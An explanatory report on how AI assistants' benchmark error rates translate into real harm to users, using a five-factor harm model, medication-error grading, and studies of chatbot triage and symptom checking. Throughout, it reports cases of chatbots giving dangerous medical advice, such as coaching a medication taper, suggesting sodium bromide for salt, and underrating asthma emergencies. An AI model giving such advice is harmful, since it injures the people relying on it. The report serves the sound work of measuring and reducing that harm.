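# How error rates found in testing relate to the harm users suffer

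## The steps from a wrong answer to harm

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language, and some of their outputs are wrong. Developers and outside researchers measure how often this happens by giving an assistant a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, and marking the outputs. The share marked wrong is the *tested error rate*. People who read this figure usually want to know how many users will be harmed. They cannot work this out from the tested error rate alone, because a wrong output harms someone only after several other things happen, most of them outside the software.

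Suppose a woman on warfarin, a blood thinner, forgot last night's tablet and asks an assistant what to do. The assistant wrongly answers that she should take two tonight, when the standard advice is never to double up. She may remember the leaflet in the box and ignore the answer, or believe it but fall asleep before taking anything. She may mention it while collecting another prescription, and the pharmacist stops her. She may take both tablets and feel nothing, which is quite likely after a single extra dose. Or she may make a habit of doubling up and end up in hospital with a bleed. A tester marking the answer would record one error in each of these cases.

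Specialists in medication safety distinguish between errors that are caught, errors that reach the patient without causing injury, and errors that injure the patient. PSNet's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer from a US government patient-safety site, uses the blood thinner heparin as its example. A wrong heparin dose on a prescription is a medication error even if a pharmacist catches it before dispensing. If the patient receives the dose and is unharmed, the primer's term is a "potential adverse drug event". PSNet's *Adverse events near misses and errors* uses the term "near miss" when there is no injury, "but only because of chance". If the patient bleeds, the error has caused an actual adverse drug event.

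A chatbot's advice has already led to a death, if the allegations in an October 2026 lawsuit are true. According to Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, a family is suing OpenAI over a 31-year-old in Seattle who died of a seizure after ChatGPT coached her in lowering the dose of her epilepsy medicine. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents allege the chatbot designed the tapering schedule. The case points to a gap in the usual safeguards, because a pharmacist who checks prescriptions has little chance of catching a patient who takes less than the label directs.

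### Five factors

The steps in the warfarin story fit into a short formula:

expected harms = N × e × m × a × h

N is the number of uses in some period, such as questions asked in a year. It measures *exposure*, the number of occasions on which harm could occur. N can instead be the number of users or conversations, as long as the other factors use the same unit.

The *error rate in use*, e, is the share of outputs that are wrong when real users ask their own questions in their own way. It can be higher than the tested error rate, because users leave out details that a test question supplies, or lower, because many of their questions are easier than those in a test.

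The next quantity is the *miss rate*, m, the share of wrong outputs that the user neither corrects nor rejects. A user who doubts a wrong answer but lets it stand still counts as having missed the error.

The factor a is the share of missed errors that someone acts on. People can act on an error by not taking a step they otherwise would have, such as seeing a doctor. For example, a Florida man's lawsuit, described in CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026), alleges that the chatbot's advice discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening blood clot in the lung.

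Last is h, the chance that harm follows once someone has acted. This is *actual harm*, meaning injury, loss or distress that a person really suffered. *Potential harm* is a grader's judgement of what an error could do if someone acted on it, and graders can judge it without any patient at all. (PSNet's "potential adverse drug event" is a different thing, a real error that happened to do no damage.)

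A pharmacist's intervention can be counted under either a or h, but not both. If she stops the patient before the second tablet, she lowers a. If a doctor has already acted on the assistant's answer by writing a prescription and she blocks it, she lowers h. When software acts without anyone reviewing its output, nobody has the chance to notice an error or hold back, so m and a are both one. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction when sorting incident reports. It counts a case as overreliance if people trusted a system without adequate checks, but not if the system simply made an error.

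A count of harms treats a rash and a death as equal, so the calculation also has to include *severity*, how bad a harm is on a stated scale. The usual method is to calculate the product separately for each grade of severity and, if a single total is wanted, to add the results using weights. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, which this method requires, and 14 of those included a principled justification for their levels.

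Yu and colleagues propose a formula similar to the five-factor one, in which expected harm is the benchmark failure rate times prevalence times severity. In their copyright example, a model fails about one time in a hundred when users try to trick it into reproducing protected text. They multiply this rate by the share of conversations containing such tricks (one in a hundred), the share of infringements that reach court (one in a thousand), about three million queries a year on a modest platform, and a typical court award of about $32,000. The result is a liability of roughly $10,000 a year. It depends heavily on which award is treated as typical, because the awards in their data range from hundreds of dollars to millions. They use the middle of the distribution on a logarithmic scale, but an expected loss calls for the ordinary average, which a few huge awards would make perhaps ten times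 higher. They offer the calculation as an order-of-magnitude illustration.

### Same test score, ten times the harm

Suppose two assistants each have a tested error rate of 5%, and each answers ten million medication questions a year. All the numbers in this example are invented. Nurses use one assistant on a hospital ward, where they ask precise questions and have the patient's chart open. Patients use the other at home.

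| | Ward assistant | Home assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Tested error rate | 5% | 5% |
| Uses (N) | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Error rate in use (e) | 4% | 8% |
| Miss rate (m) | 30% | 60% |
| Missed errors acted on (a) | 20% | 25% |
| Chance of harm once acted on (h) | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Expected harms a year | 24 | 240 |

No factor differs by more than two to one, and none of the differences is unusual. Multiplied together, they make a tenfold gap in harm that the test score does not reflect. If the home assistant's error rate were halved, both in testing and in use, and nothing else changed, it would still do five times as much harm as the ward assistant.

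Differences in how often people make each kind of request can produce a gap nearly this large on their own. Yu and colleagues combined published refusal rates, the share of harmful requests that a model turns down, with a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Requests for sexual content made up 5.9% of those conversations, and requests touching violence or extremism made up 0.8%. A model that fails on one request in ten in both categories looks equally safe in both, but in use its failures on sexual content would be more than seven times as common.

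### Why the factors belong together

Each factor after e is conditional on the steps before it. The miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that go unnoticed, a is the share of missed errors that are acted on, and h is the chance that an error causes harm once it has been missed and acted on. With these definitions, the formula is the chain rule of probability and always holds. Estimates made with it go wrong when the numbers come from studies of different errors and different people.

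Multiplying the average rate at which users miss errors by the average chance of harm can give a very wrong estimate of how many errors injure someone. Suppose half of an assistant's wrong doses are obvious and dangerous, at ten times the right amount, and half are subtle and nearly harmless. Users miss 5% of the obvious errors and 95% of the subtle ones, and they act on every error they miss. Acting on an obvious error injures one person in ten, and acting on a subtle one injures one in a thousand. The average miss rate is 50% and the average chance of harm is about 5%, so multiplying them predicts that about 2.5% of wrong doses will injure someone. The true figure is 0.3%. If users instead missed 95% of the dangerous errors and 5% of the nearly harmless ones, the averages would stay the same, but the true figure would be 4.75%.

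Real errors do vary in this way. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of reasoning that contained flaws. They missed the error and reported high agreement or trust in 27.5% of trials when the flaw was an omission, 14.5% when it was a contradiction, and 13% when it was a hallucination (invented content). Rating agreement or trust on a scale is a smaller step than acting on an answer, such as by taking a tablet. Even so, a single average miss rate would hide a twofold difference between types of error, and missing an error was associated with relying on the answer.

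The miss rate can also depend on the error rate. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer, or use the answer and check it. They choose based on how reliable they think the AI is, and update that belief after each outcome. Such users have less reason to check an assistant that is seldom wrong. Yasmin Karsan, a clinical safety officer, describes something similar among clinicians who use AI to write up consultations. "Some clinicians trust the tool after five correct consultations," she says in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *‘Complex and largely uncharted’*. But a tool that errs in one consultation in twenty has about a 77% chance of getting five in a row right. If users are less watchful with a better model, halving the error rate will cut harm by less than half.

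The same caution applies to assistants that work through long tasks on their own. If each step is independently correct 99% of the time, the chance of a run with no errors drops below one half at 69 steps. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats this calculation as only a baseline, because steps are not independent when one error makes the next more likely, and a system that detects its own error can recover and still succeed.

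Estimators who have to use a figure measured for something else should at least consider whether it makes their estimate too high or too low. Yu and colleagues do this for their copyright estimate, which uses the share of conversations containing any kind of trick. That share overstates attempts at copyright infringement because most tricks have other aims, but it also understates them because people also ask for protected text outright.

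### Harm compared with what?

Suppose the home assistant contributes to 240 injuries a year. Whether it has made its users worse off depends on the *baseline*, which is the harm they would have suffered using their ordinary resources, such as a pharmacist, a leaflet, a search engine or a guess. If the same people would have suffered 300 injuries without the assistant, it has prevented 60 on balance. If they would have suffered 100, it has added 140.

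Errors are common in ordinary medicine. *Preventable medication harm across health care settings* cites an estimate of 237 million medication errors a year in England. About 66 million of these were likely to matter clinically, according to *Mapping the prevalence and nature of drug related problems among hospitalised children*. In 2025, 68 New Zealand pharmacies spent a week recording the faults they found in prescriptions written by doctors, midwives and dentists. They reported about 1,250 faults, 26% of which would have carried a high risk of harm if the pharmacist had not intervened, according to RNZ's *Pharmacists pick up 1257 mistakes in prescriptions in a week* (2025).

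Using AI can improve on current practice. Researchers tested MEDIC, an AI tool, in Amazon Pharmacy's system for preparing prescription instructions (Stanford University, 2025). It cut near misses, here meaning mistakes that pharmacists' checks should catch, by about 33% compared with the existing system. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, pharmacists working with an AI were 1.5 times as accurate as pharmacists alone at detecting prescribing errors that could do serious harm. Both studies rightly compare the use of AI with current practice, though neither comparison counts injured patients.

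The harm from rejecting a chatbot's correct answer depends on what the user does instead. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), which concerns community health workers in India, argues that rejecting a correct answer is less harmful than acting on a wrong one. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. This argument is persuasive where the fallback is good, but weaker where the worker's own first idea was wrong and the chatbot would have corrected it.

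### Three answers

Testing counts every wrong answer, but a wrong answer causes harm only if it gets past the user, the label, perhaps a pharmacist, and then the body's own tolerance. Safety researchers call this the Swiss cheese model: every layer has holes, and harm occurs only when the holes line up. A common argument is therefore that error rates overstate harm. The English figures are consistent with this. Alongside 237 million errors, the same estimate includes 712 deaths from preventable drug reactions, about one for every 330,000 errors, though it counts only deaths during a hospital stay. A writer for Digital Health Insights describes three chatbots that gave four different answers when shown photographs of a single pill, after which the writer took the pill to a pharmacist. But someone who asks one chatbot once would see no such disagreement and might never consult a pharmacist.

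The opposite argument is that tested error rates understate harm. People often miss errors, especially in fluent prose. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, ranked the misuse of chatbots as the top health technology hazard of 2026 and pointed to their "expert-sounding responses" (*Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*). Even a low rate of harm can affect many people when use is widespread. Fierce Healthcare's *ECRI flags misuse of AI chatbots as a top health tech hazard* cites an OpenAI figure of more than 40 million people a day turning to ChatGPT for health information. If one in ten million of those daily visits led to harm, there would be about 1,460 harms a year. Yu and colleagues would treat a benchmark failure rate as a lower bound on risk in deployment, because benchmarks cover only the failures that somebody thought to test.

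Better models may still give answers that lead to harm. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) retells the case of a man who consulted ChatGPT, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months and spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning. When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, none repeated the mistake, but Illingworth found that the problem was now omissions. These were the flaws that readers in *Critical or Compliant?* most often missed and relied on. Still, the argument from scale needs care, because having forty million users increases the number of harms without increasing each user's risk, and it also multiplies the baseline harm and the benefits.

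Others hold that a tested error rate, high or low, is weak evidence about harm, because harm arises from how people and systems interact. On this view, m, a and h depend on the particular ward or household and shift as people learn, copy each other and come to trust the tool, so they can't be measured once for an assistant and printed beside its test score. The systems researcher Roel Dobbe, whom Yu and colleagues cite, argues that multiplying probabilities in this way may be the wrong method for AI, since failures emerge from the whole arrangement of people and machines rather than from one part failing at random. Yu and colleagues reply that this is also true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers still use such estimates as rough aids to decisions and add safety margins.

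People who disagree about how many errors users catch can still use the same formula and argue about the size of m, the miss rate. Dobbe objects to the formula itself. This objection depends on whether the factors stay stable enough that a miss rate measured among one group of users, with one model, helps predict the rate for other users or models.

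## Measuring the error rate users will meet

The error rate in use can differ from the rate found in testing, because real use involves a different mix of tasks and users leave out facts that test questions supply. This factor looks the easiest of the five to measure only because testers already have a similar figure.

The tasks that benchmarks test can differ greatly from the tasks people use AI for. The University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?* describes a study that sorted the 100 most common tasks in over four million prompts to Claude. Reviewing someone's work, such as checking a report for tone and clarity, was among the most frequent uses, yet in 2025 no major benchmark tested it. A model could have become much worse at this task without any change in its published scores.

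### A list of uses, weighted by frequency

Software engineers dealt with a similar problem decades ago. A large program accepts far more combinations of inputs than anyone can test, so testers have to choose which ones to try. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, recommend basing that choice on an *operational profile*, a list of the inputs a program will receive and how often each will occur. In an example profile for a telephone service, from Musa's (1999) slides, 18% of operations are voice calls that the subscriber answers, 17% are voice calls that go unanswered, 15% are faxes, and the other operations are rarer.

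If testers draw their cases at random from this list, the failure rate they measure should match the one users meet, as long as neither the program nor its use changes. Testers often skip repetitive cases to find faults faster, and then have to correct the measured rate. In Musa and Ackerman's worked example, the expected failure rate in operation is half the rate measured in testing.

In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM published data that show how much the weighting matters. He studied nine large software systems over many years and estimated how often each known fault (a mistake in the code) would cause a failure (a malfunction in use). According to *Software Metrics Programs*, a guide to measuring software quality, about 34% of the faults in each system would each make a given installation fail less than once in 5,000 years. Under 2% would each do so at least once every five years. A company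 could therefore fix a third of its known faults without its customers noticing.

The same guide describes a telecommunications system in which 80% of the faults found before release were in modules that showed no faults afterwards. Good testing had cleaned up some of these modules, and customers may hardly have used others.

A benchmark of deliberately hard questions, like a count of faults, can help developers find weaknesses but gives little idea of how often users will run into them. The comparison with IBM's software is limited, though, because an assistant may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Testers therefore have to repeat questions as well as weight them.

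### Reweighting a test score

Testers who know the error rate for each kind of task can recalculate the overall rate for any mix of tasks. They multiply each kind's error rate by its share of use and add up the results:

e = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ

Here w is the share of use made up by one kind of question, and e is the error rate on that kind. The table applies the formula to the home medication assistant from the previous section, again with invented numbers. The test contains equal numbers of four kinds of question.

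| Kind of question | Error rate | Share of test | Share of home use | Share of late-night use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a medicine is for | 1% | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Side effects | 3% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Mixing medicines | 4% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Missed or doubled doses | 12% | 25% | 20% | 60% |
| **Overall error rate** | | **5.0%** | **4.1%** | **8.3%** |

The assistant is the same in every column. Home users get fewer wrong answers overall than the test suggests because they ask many easy questions, but those who ask late at night get twice as many as the average home user. Questions about doses make up a fifth of home use and account for more than half of its errors, so extra test questions are most useful on that topic. With 48 wrong answers to 400 test questions about doses, the measured error rate is 12%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

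Reweighting doesn't correct for missing facts. Suppose half of home users leave out something important, such as a kidney problem, and the assistant gets 12% of these incomplete questions wrong. The overall rate then rises from 4.1% to about 8%, the figure the previous section used for the home assistant.

Logs can provide the shares of use. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft Copilot. Nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or a condition, and questions about personal symptoms became more common in the evening and at night. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* draws on 116,890 completed sessions with Symptomate, a public symptom checker whose logs include users' ages, main complaints and what they intended to do next. Such logs describe one product's users, and another product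 may attract different people with different complaints.

The method also assumes that, within each category, real questions are as hard as test questions. This is more plausible for narrow categories than for broad ones such as "emergencies".

### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK, run to find out how much changes when a person asks the questions. Each participant received one or two of ten written scenarios, such as one in which a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined that the problem was their own, named the medical conditions they had considered, and chose one of five courses of action, ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the scenarios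 and agreed on the best action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

Participants in three groups consulted one of three AI models from 2024, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 answers. Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition appeared.

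| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the models failed to name a relevant condition in about 5% of cases when working alone and about 31% in conversation. Command R+ did worst alone and best in conversation, though the margins of error for the conversation results overlap.

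Missing information explains part of the drop. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. Participants may have left facts out because they didn't know which ones mattered. They had not forgotten them, since they had the whole scenario in front of them.

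The models also made mistakes of their own. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

Participants then failed to use many of the correct suggestions. At most about half of the conversations that mentioned a relevant condition led to a correct final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they picked out the relevant suggestions only slightly better than chance. The five-factor formula starts from wrong outputs, so it leaves out the harm people can suffer when they ignore correct suggestions or warnings.

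The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants who used AI. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do. At most 44.2% of the participants with AI chose the best action, whichever model they used. Since people are harmed by what they do or fail to do, the comparison of actions matters more for a harm estimate, and it gives no sign that the models made people's decisions better or worse.

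### Could cheaper tests have predicted this?

Bean and colleagues checked whether two common methods would have revealed the problem. They first tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored at least 60%, the pass mark for humans, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the participants using it answered correctly.

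The researchers then replaced the participants with simulated users, which were language models instructed to play the patient and consult the assistant. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations, far more often than real people did. They were also much too uniform, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did.

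The simulations were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated users chose the right action ten percentage points more often, real users did so only two to three points more often. Simulated users' accuracy in naming conditions was unrelated to real users' accuracy. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model. Better simulated users may be possible, but these ones would have given false reassurance.

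The experiment also has limits. Its participants were paid volunteers who were not in pain or afraid, and most of the scenarios involved common conditions. The models it tested are also old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but think it is unclear whether people using them will too.

### Newer models and real symptoms

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, is the closest thing to a follow-up with real patients. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users, who described their own symptoms, to five versions of an assistant. One version, which ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash without special instructions, let the user lead the conversation. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and their accuracy was about 28% higher on average. An answer counted as accurate if the assistant's top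 five diagnoses included the one the user reported getting from a clinician. Developers can therefore recover some of the information users leave out by having the assistant ask for it.

The assistant was also more accurate than clinicians who read the same conversations, although the clinicians could not ask their own questions. Only 1,228 participants, about 9%, reported a clinician's diagnosis. They resembled the others in age and sex but may have been sicker. Breda and colleagues scored the assistant's list, not what users concluded from it, so their results do not show whether people now make better use of correct suggestions than participants did in 2024.

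Later models still often give advice before they have the facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from July 2026 in which researchers sent vague opening messages to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one case, the patient said their vomiting might be food poisoning and only later mentioned skipping insulin. In 9 of 12 tests, the first reply included self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers instructed the models to ask questions first, none of the 12 first replies included such advice. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication at the start. The study used only four cases, chosen to show the problem, so it cannot establish how common the problem is.

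*CARE-BENCH* is a larger test, with 500 cases rebuilt from medical conversations and similar sources. The patient reveals information in stages, and at each stage the model should either ask for more or recommend a suitable level of care. Hua, Na and Ayubcha tested 11 models. When the models should have asked for more information, they did so only 33.5% of the time, even when given a short instruction to be safe and focus on what to do next.

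### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its assistant for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested its advice on how urgently to seek care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They ran 60 case descriptions in 16 variants each, changing details such as the patient's race and access to care, and compared the 960 answers with doctors' judgements. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), the assistant recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department immediately. It also recommended seeing a doctor in 64.8% of responses about problems that patients could safely monitor at home.

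All 64 emergency responses came from two scenarios: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The assistant underestimated the urgency in 28 of 32 asthma responses but 5 of 32 ketoacidosis responses. After reviewers raised concerns, Ramaswamy and colleagues added scenarios for stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The assistant recommended emergency care in all 128 responses to these new scenarios.

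The headline figure therefore depends heavily on the mix of emergencies. With the six scenarios weighted equally, it falls from 52% to 17%. If asthma attacks made up one emergency in ten and ketoacidosis one in twenty, and the assistant handled all the others correctly, the figure would be just under 10%. The 16 variants add less evidence than they seem to because, as one of the paper's reviewers pointed out, most of them barely affected the advice.

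The test format also differed from ordinary use. Each prompt set out the facts neatly, required one of four letters as the answer and told the assistant to choose even if it would normally ask questions. OpenAI objected that people are meant to use the product in conversations with follow-up questions, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). Ramaswamy and colleagues argued in their reply to the reviewers that complete, orderly descriptions are the best case, so real users would probably see at least as many errors.

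*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the same 60 cases in four formats, using one variant of each case. The last column of the table covers the four descriptions of asthma and ketoacidosis that the headline figure is based on.

| Format | Acceptable advice, all 60 cases | Too little urgency, four emergency cases |
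|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, answer in prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, answer in prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, answer by letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The format made little difference to the overall score but tripled the failure rate on emergencies. When the models answered the patient-style messages in prose, they typically advised being seen the same day and going to an emergency department if certain signs appeared. The four-letter scale has no option for "today", so the AI judges scored this advice as a visit within 24 to 48 hours. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored. They have withdrawn their earlier general claim that natural prompts rescue the models' performance, which was based on 17 cases of their own. On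 the original 60 cases, the models did slightly worse when they answered patient-style messages in prose.

The original study still found a real weakness in ChatGPT Health, which repeatedly underrated the urgency of one kind of asthma attack even when it had all the facts. The six models in the replication also usually rated this attack below an emergency when they had only the symptoms and history, whatever the format, though the doctor who audited the replication doubted that it was an emergency. The replication shows that the 51.6% rate is not a stable property of AI triage. It does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test that product.

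Neither study let the patient reply, so neither measured the error rate in actual use. Real users would plausibly see at least as many errors on the same cases without follow-up questions, given how much information Bean's participants left out. That argument is weaker for actual use, where the mix of cases differs and the assistant can ask questions.

Readers could also easily misjudge how many people were exposed. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the researchers' institution, states that about 40 million people a day were using "the tool". That is the earlier figure for everyone who asks ChatGPT about health. According to Medical Economics, ChatGPT Health itself was open to only a limited number of users.

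### Choosing a test

Exam questions are cheap, have agreed answers and let testers compare models under identical conditions. They are good for finding gaps in knowledge, since a model that gets a question wrong when given all the facts will rarely do better with fewer. A high score is much less useful for predicting what will happen when a person asks.

Logged prompts show how users word their requests and what mix of tasks they bring. If graders find 80 errors in a random sample of 1,000 conversations, the error rate is 8%, give or take about 1.7 points. But the sample may contain very few of the most dangerous cases. If one conversation in 200 concerns an emergency, graders will see about five. They can sample more emergencies and then weight the results to match the true share of emergencies. Graders also can't see what the user left out, so they may approve an answer that was wrong for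 that person. And when testers replay old conversations with a new model, the user's later messages still respond to the old model's questions.

Simulated users can hold back a fact until the assistant asks for it, and testers can run thousands of them overnight. This makes them useful for checking whether a new version of the assistant asks better questions. The error rates measured with them need checking against results from real people, because simulated users matched Bean's participants poorly. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest writing the patient's answers in advance, so that testers don't have to rely on a second model to improvise a believable patient.

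Only tests with real people show both what users type and what they conclude from the conversation. Volunteers working through scenarios face no medical risk, and the testers know the right answers, but the volunteers are only acting. Testing people with real symptoms avoids that problem, but testers may never learn what was wrong with most of them. Such studies are still scarce. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, included only four studies, all of older rule-based tools.

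Scenario studies need not be very expensive. Bean paid 1,298 participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, though the researchers' time and the software cost extra. A developer could use logs to set the mix of tasks, exam questions to test each new version, and a few hundred volunteers to measure how much the error rate rises when people ask the questions themselves. In Bean's experiment, the error rate for naming a relevant condition rose about sixfold. Applying that multiplier to another model would be risky, because the rate should rise less with an assistant that asks better questions.

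## Grading errors by the harm they could do

Even an error rate that matches real use perfectly gives a misspelt drug name the same weight as a tenfold overdose. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of safety benchmarks rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates, which have this weakness. The table compares two imaginary assistants on 10,000 answers each, with every error graded by the harm it could do.

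| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 200 | 470 |
| Moderate errors | 60 | 25 |
| Severe errors | 40 | 5 |
| **Error rate** | **3%** | **5%** |
| Potential harm, grades weighted 1, 8 and 24 | 1,640 | 790 |
| Potential harm, grades weighted 1, 2 and 3 | 440 | 535 |

Assistant A has the better test score but makes eight times as many severe errors. If a severe error counts as much as 24 minor ones, A's errors could do about twice as much harm as B's. If it counts as much as three minor ones, B looks slightly worse. Yu and colleagues complain that benchmarks with numbered grades, such as 1 to 5, often don't make clear whether each step up is an equal increase in harm. Anyone who averages the grades is assuming that the steps are equal. Testers can avoid this assumption by publishing the number of errors at each grade, so that readers can apply their own weights.

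### Writing the scale

Hospitals have long graded medication errors with an index from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP). It runs from A, a situation that could lead to an error, to I, an error that may have contributed to a death. Errors in category B never reached the patient, and those in C and D reached the patient without doing harm. Categories E to H cover injuries and differ in details such as whether the patient needed hospital care or suffered permanent damage. Two nurses reading the same chart should usually choose the same category.

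The index records actual harm, so people grading an AI's answers can borrow its descriptions of injuries but must apply them to potential harm. Almost any advice could kill someone in some circumstances, so the scale should specify whether graders should consider the worst possible outcome or a reasonably likely one.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) uses a five-level scale based on rules for medical devices. It runs from minor, such as inconvenience to one patient, to catastrophic, such as several deaths. One death is "major", and so are severe but temporary injuries to several patients. The scale suits a hospital deciding whether to install a device. It fits less well into the five-factor formula, which already multiplies by the number of uses, so using the scale there would count the number of patients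 twice.

The researchers combine an error's severity with how often it occurs, and their lowest frequency band covers errors that occur less than 1% of the time. A tool that makes an error in 0.5% of notes falls in that band, but it will still make that error 5,000 times in a million notes.

### Getting graders to agree

At least two people should grade each error separately, without knowing which assistant made it. The simplest measure of their agreement is the percentage of errors that they grade alike. It can flatter them, because two people who rarely use the top grade will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

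κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. If two doctors each call 50 of 1,000 errors severe, with only 15 in common, they agree on 93% of the errors. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.26.

The testers must also decide what to do when graders disagree. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, counted every assessment separately. In 2023, when hospitals were starting to use GPT-4 to draft replies to patients, they asked six cancer doctors to assess its drafts for 100 invented messages. Each doctor assessed 26 drafts, so that 56 drafts were assessed twice and 44 once. In 11 of the 156 assessments (7.1%), the doctor thought the draft posed a risk of severe harm, and in one (0.6%) a risk of death.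 Because these percentages are shares of assessments, the 11 assessments could concern as few as six drafts or as many as 11.

Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was or failed to convey it. Doctors may also differ in how they judge and convey urgency. When two doctors answered the same message without AI, their replies had little content in common (average kappa 0.10). Graders who would have written different replies may disagree about whether a draft omits something.

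The 7.1% figure describes what a model that is now several generations old might have done if clinicians had sent its drafts unedited. In live trials covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, however, clinicians used few of the drafts and almost always had to edit the ones they sent.

### Counting what is missing

Graders can only find an omission if they know what the assistant should have written. Asgari and colleagues could look for omissions as well as false statements because they were testing summaries, which can be checked against their source. GPT-4 turned transcripts of medical consultations into notes, in 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each. Two doctors compared every note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left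 uncorrected.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | 191 | 1,712 |
| Published rate | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Share graded major | 44% | 16.7% |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. This is true of individual errors, but the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. The published rates make this difference look smaller because they divide hallucinations by the number of sentences in the notes and omissions by the number in the transcripts, which had almost four times as many.

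No single version of the software had these average rates. In one experiment, the model had to extract a list of facts before writing, and its 25 notes contained 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. Another set of instructions produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, whose product they were improving, so they had an interest in both finding better versions and reporting them.

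Few researchers grade errors by the harm they could do. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries, only one of which analysed the risk to patients from the model's errors. The review's lead author has since developed a grading method with colleagues, described in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026). It adapts an engineering technique in which people list the ways a system can fail and rank them by how serious they are.

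An average can hide omissions concentrated in one kind of question. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions in medical answers from 0 (best) to 4. On one question about harm reduction (making a risky activity less dangerous), GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five attempts, while four of the other five models averaged 0.2 or less. Yet GPT-5.2 scored 0 on several questions in another category.

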